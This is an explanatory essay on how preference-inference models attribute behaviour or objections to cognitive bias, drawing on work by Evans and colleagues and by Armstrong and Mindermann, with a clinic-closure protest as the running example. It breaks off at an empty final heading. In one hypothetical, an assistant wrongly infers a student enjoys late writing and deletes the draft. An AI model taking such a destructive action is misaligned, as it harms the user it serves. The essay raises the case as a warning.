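# Cognitive-bias models in preference inference and the dismissal of objections as false consciousness

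## What it means to put an objection down to bias

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. Social networks do it when they choose which posts to show, and developers of language models do it when they turn people's ratings of answers into a training target. The simplest methods assume that people choose what they like best. But people also choose out of ignorance, impatience or habit, so some researchers model those failings and correct for them. In this setting, a bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from what the person's own values and evidence support.

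A decision-maker can apply the same correction to an objection, which here means any expressed opposition to a decision, from one complaint to a mass protest. A bias attribution is the claim that an objection comes from a bias and not from a harm, a reason or a value. The decision-maker dismisses the objection if they go further and give it no weight and no answer on its merits. Attributing objections to bias is older than computers. Political theorists call one version the charge of false consciousness, which holds that people can fail to see their real interests because of their social position. A milder version appears in the debate over nudging people towards what they supposedly want.

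### The clinic and four readings of a protest

Suppose an automated planning office runs a district's health services. It forecasts travel times, costs and medical outcomes, and concludes that the district should close a small local clinic and send the patients to a larger hospital with more specialists and newer equipment. Residents sign a petition, fill a hall and march in protest. The office must now decide how to interpret the protest, and there are at least four possible interpretations.

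The residents may be reporting a harm that the office missed. This happened in Troy, New York, where a hospital company planned to close a birth centre. KFF Health News reported that campaigners ran their own survey and found that one resident in four had no access to a car and would have trouble getting to Albany. An official impact assessment and a community-led one then both found serious consequences for poorly served patients, according to *Coalition Power*, an account from the campaign's side published by the US trade union AFT. In April 2024 the company withdrew the plan and accepted a $5 million state grant.

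Other harms are harder to see. Monsees and Westphal (2025), in *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, followed 383,502 German patients whose family doctor had stopped practising. On average these patients found a new doctor within about three and a half months, and their death rate did not rise. Yet they remained about 5 per cent less likely to see a family doctor in any given quarter, and the new doctors recorded fewer cases of heart failure and diabetes, most likely because they missed some. An office that checked only deaths and whether patients found a new doctor would find nothing wrong. Under the harm reading, the office therefore corrects its forecast and runs the comparison again, and it may still decide to close the clinic, perhaps providing a minibus service.

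Alternatively, the forecast may be sound but the office has scored the wrong things. Stewart (2019), in *A sociology of public responses to hospital change and closure*, interviewed 44 members of the public about planned changes to hospitals in Scotland. They valued nurses who had time for patients, steady jobs in a seasonal economy, and the "presence" of a hospital in a town that was losing its other services. "It's minging, but it's ours", one said of a run-down building. Official documents rarely described the hospitals in such terms. An office that has left out a value has to add it to the outcomes it scores and ask residents how much it matters to them against the gains at the hospital, because better travel data will not correct the omission.

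The protest may also rest on a false belief. Barratt, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Factors that Influence the Way Communities Respond to Proposals for Major Changes*, interviewed 28 people in two English areas, one of which faced the closure of its emergency department. Only two would consider a longer journey for a better service. Most believed that quicker access means better outcomes, and some expected the number of patients at the nearest remaining hospital to double.

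Whether the belief about travel is false depends on the town. *When Hospitals Close, Frequent Fears About Care Aren't Realized* (Connecticut Public, 2015) covered a Harvard study of 195 US hospital closures, which found that death rates generally did not worsen afterward. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* (Ridha, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found mixed results. One research team found no increase in deaths where closures added a median of nine minutes to the journey. Another found that deaths from heart attacks stayed higher for years where closures added more than half an hour. In one of the studies, rural patients lost an average of 26 minutes and urban patients five. So the office should check the belief against the journey residents would actually make to the hospital, then tell them what it found. If the belief was driving the protest, the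 protest should shrink. In the area that Barratt and colleagues studied, doctors explained the case for closure in detail, but many people still opposed it. They may have distrusted the evidence or had other grounds.

The last reading is bias, most obviously status quo bias, a pull towards whatever arrangement already exists. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found it in experiments and in university staff's real choices of health plan, and a replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, found it again in three of four scenarios. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable, more expensive power and the other with unreliable, cheaper power. Both groups chose among the same six packages. About 60 per cent of each group picked the package they already had, and fewer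 than 6 per cent picked what the other group had. By analogy, if the residents had always used the hospital and the office had proposed a clinic, they might have defended the hospital just as hard. Under this reading, the office estimates what residents would want without the attachment and acts on that estimate. It can keep its forecast, its list of outcomes and its plan. That makes bias the easiest reading for the office to adopt, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence first.

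A real protest will usually mix all four, sometimes in one person, and they are easy to confuse. In one of Stewart's cases, an official report on the public consultation listed the idea that the threatened hospital was a local hospital among the public's "misunderstandings". The officials had a point about which patients it served, but the residents may have been saying what the place meant to them. If so, the officials listed a value as a false belief.

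### Working backwards from behaviour

A computer that infers a person's preferences needs a reward function and a planner. The reward function describes numerically how much the person values each outcome. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns those values into actions. Anyone who knew both could predict the person's behaviour. For example, a woman who values short waits above everything and plans well will go wherever the queue is shortest.

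Preference inference works backwards from a person's behaviour to what they value. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), the computer starts with a range of possible reward functions. For each one, it calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be if that were what the person valued, and it then assigns more probability to the candidates that make the behaviour likely.

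Whether a computer attributes an objection to preference or to bias depends on the planner it assumes. A resident might drive past the hospital every week on her way to the clinic. If she knows what both places offer and plans well, she evidently prefers the clinic. If she goes there out of habit, or has never heard that the hospital takes patients without an appointment, the same trips are much weaker evidence of a preference. Her protest is ambiguous in the same way, since she might join the march because she plans well and strongly prefers the clinic, or because she prefers it only weakly but overreacts to any loss. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes the general point that an observer can explain any particular behaviour either by a term in the reward function or by a bias in the planner.

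### Noise, ignorance, short-sightedness and inconsistency

Models of preference inference usually treat human error as random noise. They assume that people mostly do what serves their preferences and occasionally make mistakes in no particular direction. A single number, the rationality parameter β, sets how closely choices follow preferences. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it rises, they come closer to always choosing what they value most. With enough observations, noise has little effect on the inferred preferences. If a thousand residents fill in a form and thirty tick the wrong box by accident, their mistakes will rarely change which side has the majority.

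Bias shifts errors in one direction, so more observations do not average it out. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that allows only for random slips will infer, after enough observations, that this person values smoking. It may predict the person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they want. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same contrast between random error and bias for the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random error in their training data, but they learn errors that consistently lean in one direction.

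This matters for the clinic because random errors do not put a thousand people on the same side of a question. An office whose model contains only noise has to treat a large protest as strong evidence that residents mind, unless it sets β close to zero and learns nothing from anything they do. Once the model contains a shared bias, the size of the protest is much weaker evidence, since a bias common to the whole town would also produce a large protest. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a correction of this general kind for language models, which gives less weight to a human judgement when a language model flags it as probably biased. The paper includes a warning about the risk of paternalism.

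What a decision-maker should do about a systematic failing depends on its kind. Ignorance is the simplest kind. A man sets out for a noodle shop, finds it closed and settles for the vegetarian cafe further on. An observer who assumes that he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted the cafe all along. Evans and colleagues count false beliefs like his among the systematic departures from ideal choice, but he reasoned well from what he knew, so he is not biased in the sense used here. He needs information, as do residents who have not heard about a new bus to the hospital.

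Short-sighted people give too little weight to what comes later, or look only a few steps ahead. Residents might dread six months of disruption and hardly think about the ten years of better care that follow. It is hard for an outsider to establish that someone is short-sighted, because giving the distant future little weight may reflect what that person values. The hospitals in Stewart's study mainly served elderly people, and a woman of eighty-five who cares little about a benefit due in fifteen years has made no mistake.

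Inconsistency is a different problem, in which a person's own ranking of the options reverses as time passes. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, this person takes the $100. Someone for whom every day of waiting halves the value of a sum would choose the $100 in both cases, and so is extremely impatient but consistent. Residents who backed the merger in a consultation two years ago and march against it in the week of the closure look inconsistent in this way. The office then has to work out which of their two judgements to respect, because the earlier one was calmer but the later one may reflect something they have learned since.

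### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "They object because of status quo bias" may be claiming at once that a bias causes the objection, that the objection is mistaken, and that the office may ignore it. Each claim needs its own support, even if the decision-maker has already established the one before it.

The claim about causes concerns the residents' psychology. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether the person would still prefer the option on learning that it was not the status quo. The office could ask people in a similar district that has never had a clinic whether they would give up some of the hospital's advantages to get one. If hardly anyone would, the residents are probably protesting partly because the clinic already exists.

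This does not show that the protesters are wrong. Nebel's good reasons for staying put include the drawbacks of switching and the value of a known option when the alternative is uncertain. He also argues that a preference can depend on a thing's already existing and still be fully rational. His argument fits one of Stewart's hospitals, which townspeople paid for by subscription in the 1910s and a later generation raised money to extend. People in a town without that history would not have this reason to want the building, so the preference would fail Nebel's test, but it is hard to say what error the townspeople are making. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord discuss, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Although Bostrom and Ord are much readier than Nebel to find bias, they accept that the choice need not be irrational if the students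 had simply grown fond of what they held.

Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord define it as an inappropriate preference for the existing state of affairs, so showing it in their sense requires showing an error. Nebel defines it as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not that is an error. An office could easily gather evidence for the disposition and then report that it had found an error.

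Even if someone has reasoned badly, their conclusion may be true. A resident who would oppose any change, and who has never looked at a bus timetable, may still be right that the plan strands everyone without a car. And a careful person with no particular attachment to the clinic can be wrong if the local paper printed the wrong journey time.

An objection also shouldn't be ignored just because it contains a mistake. In *Beyond NIMBYs and NOOMBYs* (NOOMBY stands for "not out of my back yard"), Stewart and Aitken (2015) criticise the habit of treating opponents of hospital closures as irrational, often on the basis of studies that never asked the public anything. They argue that even if research shows a closure is rational, that does not make opposition to it illegitimate. The people who told Barratt and colleagues that patient numbers would double may well have exaggerated, but the consultation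 document had included very little about how the remaining hospitals would cope. Dismissing their fear as bias would have left that gap in place. The researchers instead advised health managers to publish credible plans for the extra patients.

The label given to an objection can also determine in advance how much discussion takes place. Stewart sorted the objections reported in earlier research and found that researchers presented fears about access and distrust of the authorities as open to negotiation, but emotional attachment as a more or less immovable obstacle.

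A decision-maker can also overrule an objection without thinking it mistaken. When the health company Aspirus decided to close its clinic in Silver Bay, Minnesota, the state health department could hold a hearing and put residents' testimony on record, but it could not stop or delay the closure. According to North Shore Journal (2026), the company gave its financial reasons, and nobody at the hearing seriously argued that the closure would improve care in the town. Overruling the residents on those grounds at least did not require disputing their account of what they would lose. If the company had put their objection down to bias, it would have been telling them that the loss was not what they took it to be.

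## Models of short-sighted, misinformed and inconsistent people

A decision-maker who wants to tell people that a loss is smaller than they think needs an account of how their thinking goes wrong. Evans and colleagues wrote such an account precisely enough for a computer to use. Their model allows for ignorance, inconsistency and random mistakes at once. The computer uses it to estimate a person's values, beliefs and failings together from a record of what that person does.

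### From values to choices

The model starts with the softmax rule, which turns the expected value of each action into the probability of choosing it. The probability of action a is e^(β × EU(a)) divided by the sum of the same term over all the actions. Here EU(a) is the total value the planner expects to follow from a, β is the rationality parameter, and e is about 2.718.

Suppose a resident values a visit to the clinic at 2 and a visit to the hospital at 1. With β at 0, she picks each half the time. With β at 1, she picks the clinic 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 3, 95 per cent. If she valued the clinic at 4, she would pick it 95 per cent of the time even with β at 1, so under this rule people make large mistakes less often than small ones.

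Economists call the same formula the logit model, and usually write it with a parameter that is the inverse of β. They interpret the randomness differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' interpretation, people always choose the best option and only look erratic because they know things the observer does not. A resident who usually goes to the clinic but one week goes to the hospital may have made a mistake, or her daughter may have started work there. The formula fits both explanations equally well, so people may have had reasons even for the choices that the model labels as noise.

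### A ranking that reverses

Evans and colleagues model inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, a standard account of temptation and procrastination in psychology and economics. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts the future.

Setting k to 1 reproduces the earlier reversal between $100 and $110 a day later. Today the $100 is worth its full amount, and tomorrow's $110 is worth half, or $55. With both payments 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44. The larger sum is worth more until the smaller one is nine days off, when both are worth $10. After that, the smaller sum is worth more.

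The reversal happens because a one-day delay matters less the further away it is. Moving a payment from today to tomorrow halves its value, whereas moving it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its value by about 3 per cent, which the extra $10 more than makes up for.

In slides for a talk on this work, Evans and colleagues also describe a simpler kind of short-sightedness, in which the planner ignores every reward and penalty beyond some cut-off. In a variant, the planner ignores only the value of what it might learn after that point, so a person modeled this way sees little reason to try an unfamiliar restaurant.

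### Two walks past the donut store

Discounters' behavior also depends on how they expect to choose later. A naive planner assumes that their later self will rank the options as they do today, while a sophisticated planner knows that the ranking will change and plans around it. Mathematically, the two differ only in the delay they use to predict a later choice. Naive planners keep counting the delay from today, while sophisticated planners reset it to zero at the time of that choice.

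Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two characters looking for lunch. Alice and Beth both think the Vegetarian Cafe is better than the Donut Store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to the cafe, but it leads past a branch of the Donut Store and she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to the cafe.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same values produce both walks. Suppose k is 1, delay is measured in steps, and the donuts are worth 6 and the cafe 10 before discounting. The nearer branch is 7 steps from the start, the branch on Alice's path is 8 and the cafe is 10. At the start, the cafe is worth 10/11 to Alice, or 0.91, and the nearer branch 6/8, or 0.75, so she sets off for the cafe. Seven steps later, she is one step from the donuts and three from the cafe, so the donuts are worth 6/2, or 3, and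 the cafe only 10/4, or 2.5.

Beth does this calculation before she leaves. The short path would end in donuts, which are worth 0.67 to her from eight steps away. A 12-step detour gets her to the cafe, which is worth 0.77 and also narrowly beats the nearer branch. If the detour took 13 steps, she would go straight to the nearer branch instead.

Alice's odd walk narrows down what her preferences could be. If she simply wanted donuts, she would have gone to the nearer branch. With these numbers, she would also have gone there if the cafe had been worth less than 8.25 to her, and she would have walked past the donuts if it had been worth more than 12. In the original example, the computer similarly concludes that either Alice behaves very erratically, or she is naive and values the cafe more than the donuts, but not too much more.

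### False beliefs

So far Alice and Beth know which places are open. To allow for ignorance, Evans and colleagues give each person a probability distribution over states of the world, which assigns a probability to each way things might be. The man who found the noodle shop closed might have set out 85 per cent sure it was open. If he valued noodles at 8, the trip was worth 6.8 to him before any discounting. When he saw the shutters, he revised his probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

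His route to the cafe may be the same as Beth's, so someone who sees only the walk has to consider both that the walker was avoiding donuts and that he wanted noodles but had the wrong opening hours. The second explanation requires that he was confident the noodle shop was open and liked noodles a lot. If he knew it was shut, the walk is no evidence about whether he likes noodles.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the goal is not in doubt. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game and used the direction of each serve to estimate what the server believed about the odds. A planning office that studies a protest cannot assume a goal in this way, because it is unsure of both what the residents believe and what they want.

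### Estimating everything at once

In the full model, a candidate explanation of a person has five parts: a reward function, a set of beliefs, a type of planner (consistent, naive or sophisticated), a discount rate k and a value of β. The computer works backwards from behaviour as before, but it now scores combinations of all five parts instead of reward functions alone. Evans and colleagues started by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally plausible. The output is a probability for each explanation, so it shows which values occur together, such as a steep discount rate and a high value for the cafe.

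This method can conclude that someone prefers the option they chose less often. In one example, a person eats at the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once, and the method gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe. The cafe visit decides the result because the person took Beth's long way round, which someone who just likes donuts has no reason to do. Someone who prefers the cafe but is prone to temptation might take that route and still end up with donuts on the other two days.

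For a rough calculation, again with made-up figures, suppose a plain donut lover buys donuts with probability 0.9 on each of the two days and takes the long walk to the cafe by accident with probability 0.05. The probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04. Suppose a tempted cafe lover does each of the three with probability 0.4, which gives 0.064 for all three. If the two explanations were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the person is a tempted cafe lover is now about 0.61. It rises to 0.80 if the probability of an accidental long walk is only 0.02. In the actual model, too, the probability rose further above 0.59 as Evans and colleagues allowed for less random error. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference was that the person preferred donuts and that the detour was a random mistake.

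The slides apply the method to a man who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then does nothing for the seven days before the deadline. A consistent planner would do the work promptly if he cared enough, and otherwise would not promise, because each day with an unfulfilled promise slightly lowers his utility. A naive discounter might well promise, because he expects to do the work the next day, and each day he expects the same again. Under either model, the inferred value he places on helping his friend is fairly low, but it is higher when the model includes discounting, because procrastination then explains part of his failure.

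These conclusions depend on a choice that Evans and colleagues made before analysing any data. They define a person's preferences as what the person would value without discounting. Alice therefore prefers the cafe by definition, whatever she feels when she reaches the donut shop. Research on lending often makes a similar choice. As *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) recounts, economists who study naive borrowers judge them by the wishes of a long-run self who is not biased towards the present, and find that they borrow too much and repay too late. The paper offers an alternative in which borrowers' patience varies at random, but their preferences are consistent and they carry out the plans they made for each level of patience. The fully naive borrower is an extreme case who is certain of being patient later. The paper suggests that consistent preferences call for a different standard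 of welfare. Two models can therefore describe a borrower's actions and beliefs in the same way but differ on whether to judge the borrower's welfare by the wishes of the long-run self. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) raises the prior question of whether anyone can identify a person's bias from behaviour at all.

### What onlookers made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues tested their model by asking people to explain the same behaviour. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations, so they treated agreement with people's explanations as evidence for the model.

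In the first experiment, 120 participants in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had seen the character go to the cafe twice before and knew that the character had accurate information. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Both groups gave their highest ratings to temptation, which Alice gave in to and Beth avoided. They gave lower ratings to the explanations that the character wanted variety, liked donuts better or wanted a long walk. The set-up made this result likely, because participants had just seen evidence that the character preferred the cafe and could not explain the walk by ignorance.

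In the second experiment, participants saw one walk, with no history and no assurance about what the character knew, and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. "The temptation was too much to fight", one wrote about Alice. But explanations based on inconsistency ranked below those based on a false belief, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer branch, or a simple preference, such as her liking the second one more. The computer and the participants agreed on which three kinds of explanation ranked highest for each walk. In the computer's case, inconsistency ranked lower because a biased planner produces these walks only if the values fall within a narrow range, as in the sum for Alice above. So the model infers a bias from strange behaviour only when a history makes the other explanations less likely.

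The third experiment showed 50 people the three lunches and asked which place the character preferred. The cafe got 54 per cent, with a margin of error of 7 points, which Evans and colleagues compared with the computer's 0.59. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is a share of people and the second is the confidence of a single model. The result counts against the idea that people simply take whatever someone chooses most often to be what that person values most, because about half of the participants did not. It is weak evidence that people favour the cafe, because the margin of error includes an even split.

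All three experiments measure how well the model matches onlookers' explanations. Alice and Beth are figures on a grid, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. If onlookers share a mistake about why people behave as they do, a model that agrees with them will repeat it. The officials in Stewart's Scottish case who recorded a value under "misunderstandings" were also onlookers. Evans and colleagues saw this limitation, and one of their two priorities for further work was finding alternatives to human judgement as a standard for testing such models.

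### Forgetting, inattention and limited foresight

Ten years later, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little research on how to infer the values of people with limited rationality, or on how to tell poor planning from mistaken beliefs. Most of the existing research has added new kinds of limitation.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who reason well but have poor memories, such as someone who hunts for a phone in several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. In the model, each stored observation has a fixed chance of being lost at every step. The person uses Bayes' rule to work out what the remaining memories imply, then acts sensibly on the result. This is closer to the man at the noodle shop than to Alice, since the fault lies in what the person believes, not in how they weigh the options.

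The test used a T-shaped maze. A simulated user looks into a room at the bottom, sees an object such as a ball, and has to walk to the arm that holds the same object. Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the matching arm. Those with a 40 per cent chance of losing each memory at every step stayed to look several times. This is sensible because a single memory has only about a 22 per cent chance of surviving three steps, while three separate memories have about a 52 per cent chance that at least one survives. Users with a 70 per cent chance of losing each memory set off, forgot, and went back to check. Users with no memory guessed without looking.

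Zhu and colleagues then worked backwards from movements to estimate the rate of forgetting. The average error in the estimate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. In one run the estimate wavered for a while between 40 and 60 per cent, because the two rates can lead to similar actions. An automated assistant used these estimates to decide how to help. It rarely intervened with users who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to go.

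The results are impressive for the conditions tested, but those conditions made the task easier. The users were simulated with the same model of memory that the computer used to interpret them, and the computer was given both the layout of the maze and the users' goal, which was to reach the matching object. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that a computer can estimate a user's forgetfulness when the goal is given. Alice's case is harder because the goal is also in question.

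People also plan with limited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) considers drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota watches for ice, while someone from southern California may not consider it. An observer who assumes that the Californian sees everything might conclude that she does not mind skidding. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with various tendencies to overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover those tendencies from 125 drives each. They did well with cones, where the penalty for a collision was small, and worse with parked cars, where it was large. The model assumes that drivers pay more attention when the stakes are high, so even a driver inclined to overlook parked cars usually notices them, which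 makes the biases that could do the most damage among the hardest to detect.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people steering a figure across a simulated road and 47 people driving a simulated car past slower traffic on a highway. Their model contains several planners that look different distances ahead but share one reward function, and it estimates from the situation how far ahead the person is looking. It predicted people's next action correctly 65 per cent of the time in the crossing task, compared with 55 per cent for a standard model with unlimited foresight. In the highway task, the figures were 72 and 63 per cent.

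That is an improvement, but it does not show that the model has found what people value. A program that copied their past actions, with no account of values or foresight, scored 69 and 79 per cent. The values that Kim and colleagues inferred differed from those of the standard model only about as much as either model's results differ from one run to the next. In these tasks, a more realistic planner mainly improved the predictions.

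Kim and colleagues also compared the estimates with participants' questionnaire answers. More anxious people varied their foresight less on the crossing, but the correlation was weak (about −0.3) and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task performance. Impulsive people tended to look less far ahead near a vehicle on the crossing and further ahead on the highway. The researchers suggest that impulsive people exaggerate the adjustments everyone else makes, though the result for the crossing could easily be chance. This comparison comes closer than the donut experiments to checking a model against the person it describes. However, the questionnaires covered traits such as anxiety and impulsivity but did not cover what participants had been trying to do or how far ahead they had been thinking.

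*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), a later study by the team behind the maze, models an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program, which the user accepts or rejects. The chance of acceptance rises with the value of the change and falls with the effort of checking it. A user may therefore reject a large revision that would have been an improvement, because they cannot tell whether it is one. The study, which again used only simulations, found that an assistant can learn more from a proposal that the user will probably reject than from one that the user is sure to accept. It can then propose a smaller change that the user is able to judge.

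### What the models are for

The work is meant throughout to help the person whose behaviour the computer interprets. Evans and colleagues expect people to delegate more of their decisions to computers, from what to read to how to plan a journey, and they want the computers to act on what people value, not just on what they did last time. Their slides list helping people overcome their biases as an aim of the work.

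These models could most obviously help a smoker who wants to quit. A recommendation system that treated her daily cigarette as a preference would offer her tobacco. One that allowed for temptation could infer that she values quitting and help her avoid cigarettes, as Beth avoids temptation by planning a route away from the shop. It would also have evidence that the donut experiments lacked, because the smoker regrets smoking and can say that she wants to stop.

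## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

The smoker's regret is useful evidence because her smoking alone does not show whether she values cigarettes or gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot tell which is true, however long they watch her, without also assuming something about how she plans.

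### A planner for every reward function

The proof assumes that the observer, here the planning office, knows a resident's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation she could face, including those that never arise. The office can therefore predict her perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching her. It then looks for a reward function and a planner that together produce her policy.

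The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the resident's actual policy. This planner produces the same behaviour whether the reward function favours the clinic, opposes it or concerns only stamp collecting. Every possible reward function is therefore consistent with everything she will ever do.

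The proof is short because the definition of a planner allows silly ones. An observer who wants to exclude them has to say which planners are silly, and cannot work that out from the resident's behaviour alone.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling the value of every outcome is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch someone who plans perfectly in enough different environments. A more troublesome result in economics, which Rawat and Rust trace to the 1990s, is that behaviour does not determine a person's values, beliefs and discount rate together without further restrictions. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse because the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences, and even observing the person in every environment would not resolve it.

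Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related point in a 2015 essay. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour lets a machine imitate people, but to do better than people the machine also needs a way to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't provide one. Christiano thought that simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or setting policy. Deciding where a district's patients should go seems much closer to setting policy than to driving.

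### Three accounts of the protest that nobody believes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour. One combines an indifferent planner, which produces the same actions whatever the person values, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the residents sign, shout and march without caring about anything.

Another explanation combines a fully rational planner with a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. On this account, the residents march on Saturday because they want to march on Saturday, and someone who ticks the wrong box on the consultation form wanted to tick it.

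The remaining pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. The planner is perfectly anti-rational, so it always picks the worst action available, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does. Under this pair, the residents march because marching is the option they like least.

These three accounts sound absurd, but each gives the residents the same score at every moment (0, 1 or −1, depending on the account), whether or not the clinic closes. An office that adopted any of them would conclude that the closure would not make the residents worse off.

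Sign reversal also works on a sensible account. Suppose the residents want the clinic to stay open and protest because protest might save it. The reversed account, in which they want it closed and systematically choose the actions least likely to get it closed, predicts the same march.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists often reject silly explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. In any pair that fits the resident, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. Each of the three silly pairs consists of the policy plus a brief instruction, such as "ignore the values", so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible pair and the same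 pair with both signs reversed are also about equally long, because reversing the signs takes very little code.

This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number can be written in short code. The assumption is needed because someone could design a language that encodes the sensible account as a single character and makes everything else very long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the assumption is easy to accept for ordinary programming languages.

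Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account of a person's biases and preferences is more complex than an absurd one. If they are wrong, favouring simpler explanations would not lead to the absurd account. They argue that a sensible account has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person, so behaviour alone cannot settle them. They also note that nobody has found a simple method for separating values from errors, despite a very long search.

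These reasons make the conjecture plausible but don't establish it. A long account can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people do pursue values and make characteristic errors, the shortest program for a resident's policy might contain those values and errors, and the silly pairs would then be slightly longer because they would have to include that program. Even then, the sensible account would be shorter than its mirror image by only the few symbols needed to reverse the signs, which is a weak basis for deciding whether a town wants its clinic.

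Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains if one also counts a program's running time. Insisting on a simple reward function does not help either, because a reward function of zero is as simple as possible.

They measure a wrong choice by its regret, the value lost compared with the best available course of action, judged by the person's true reward function. Drawing on earlier work about corrupted reward signals, they report that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the residents value keeping the clinic at 1 and closing it at −1, or the other way round, and the office cannot tell which. A wrong decision has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no other method guarantees less. This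 worst-case result shows that the office cannot rule out large mistakes from behaviour alone, not that such mistakes are likely.

### Learning the bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* investigates how much a computer can learn given some assumptions. In its opening example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that attributed the missed deadline to temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

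To avoid choosing a bias in advance, the researchers used a neural network as the planner and let it learn from examples. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, since someone who always picks the worst action is also consistent across tasks, so they tried adding each of two further assumptions.

One version assumed that the person is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the computer then adjusted the network and the estimated values together until they fitted the person's behaviour. The other version assumed that the observer knows the person's goals in some tasks. The network learned from those tasks how the person plans, and the computer used what it had learned to infer the goals in the rest.

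The people were simulated characters on random 14-by-14 grids, with a reward or penalty on seven squares of each grid. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, were naive or sophisticated discounters, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each type also came in a version that made random mistakes. The computer received 8,000 examples, and in the known-goals version it also received the goals for 7,000 of them. The researchers then measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

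| What the computer assumed or learned | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned the planner, with goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Assumed choices that are optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |

So learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But when the researchers removed the near-optimal start and adjusted the planner and values together from scratch, the score fell to 2.6 per cent. That version still predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it predicted the perfect planner's moves correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. Its planner and values together fitted the behaviour but were almost useless as an account of what the character wanted, much as one would expect from the theorem.

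Neural networks also introduced errors. For characters who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the learned planners about 87 per cent. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact calculation also did better for discounters who made no random mistakes, even though it did not model their discounting. For some characters who made random mistakes, however, it recovered only 9 per cent, and its average over all characters was 72 per cent, below both learning methods.

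The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may be the hardest to defend in the clinic's case. The researchers themselves expect people's biases to differ between kinds of task, so a record of how residents choose a supermarket may reveal little about how they think about losing a doctor.

### When the observer already knows the bias

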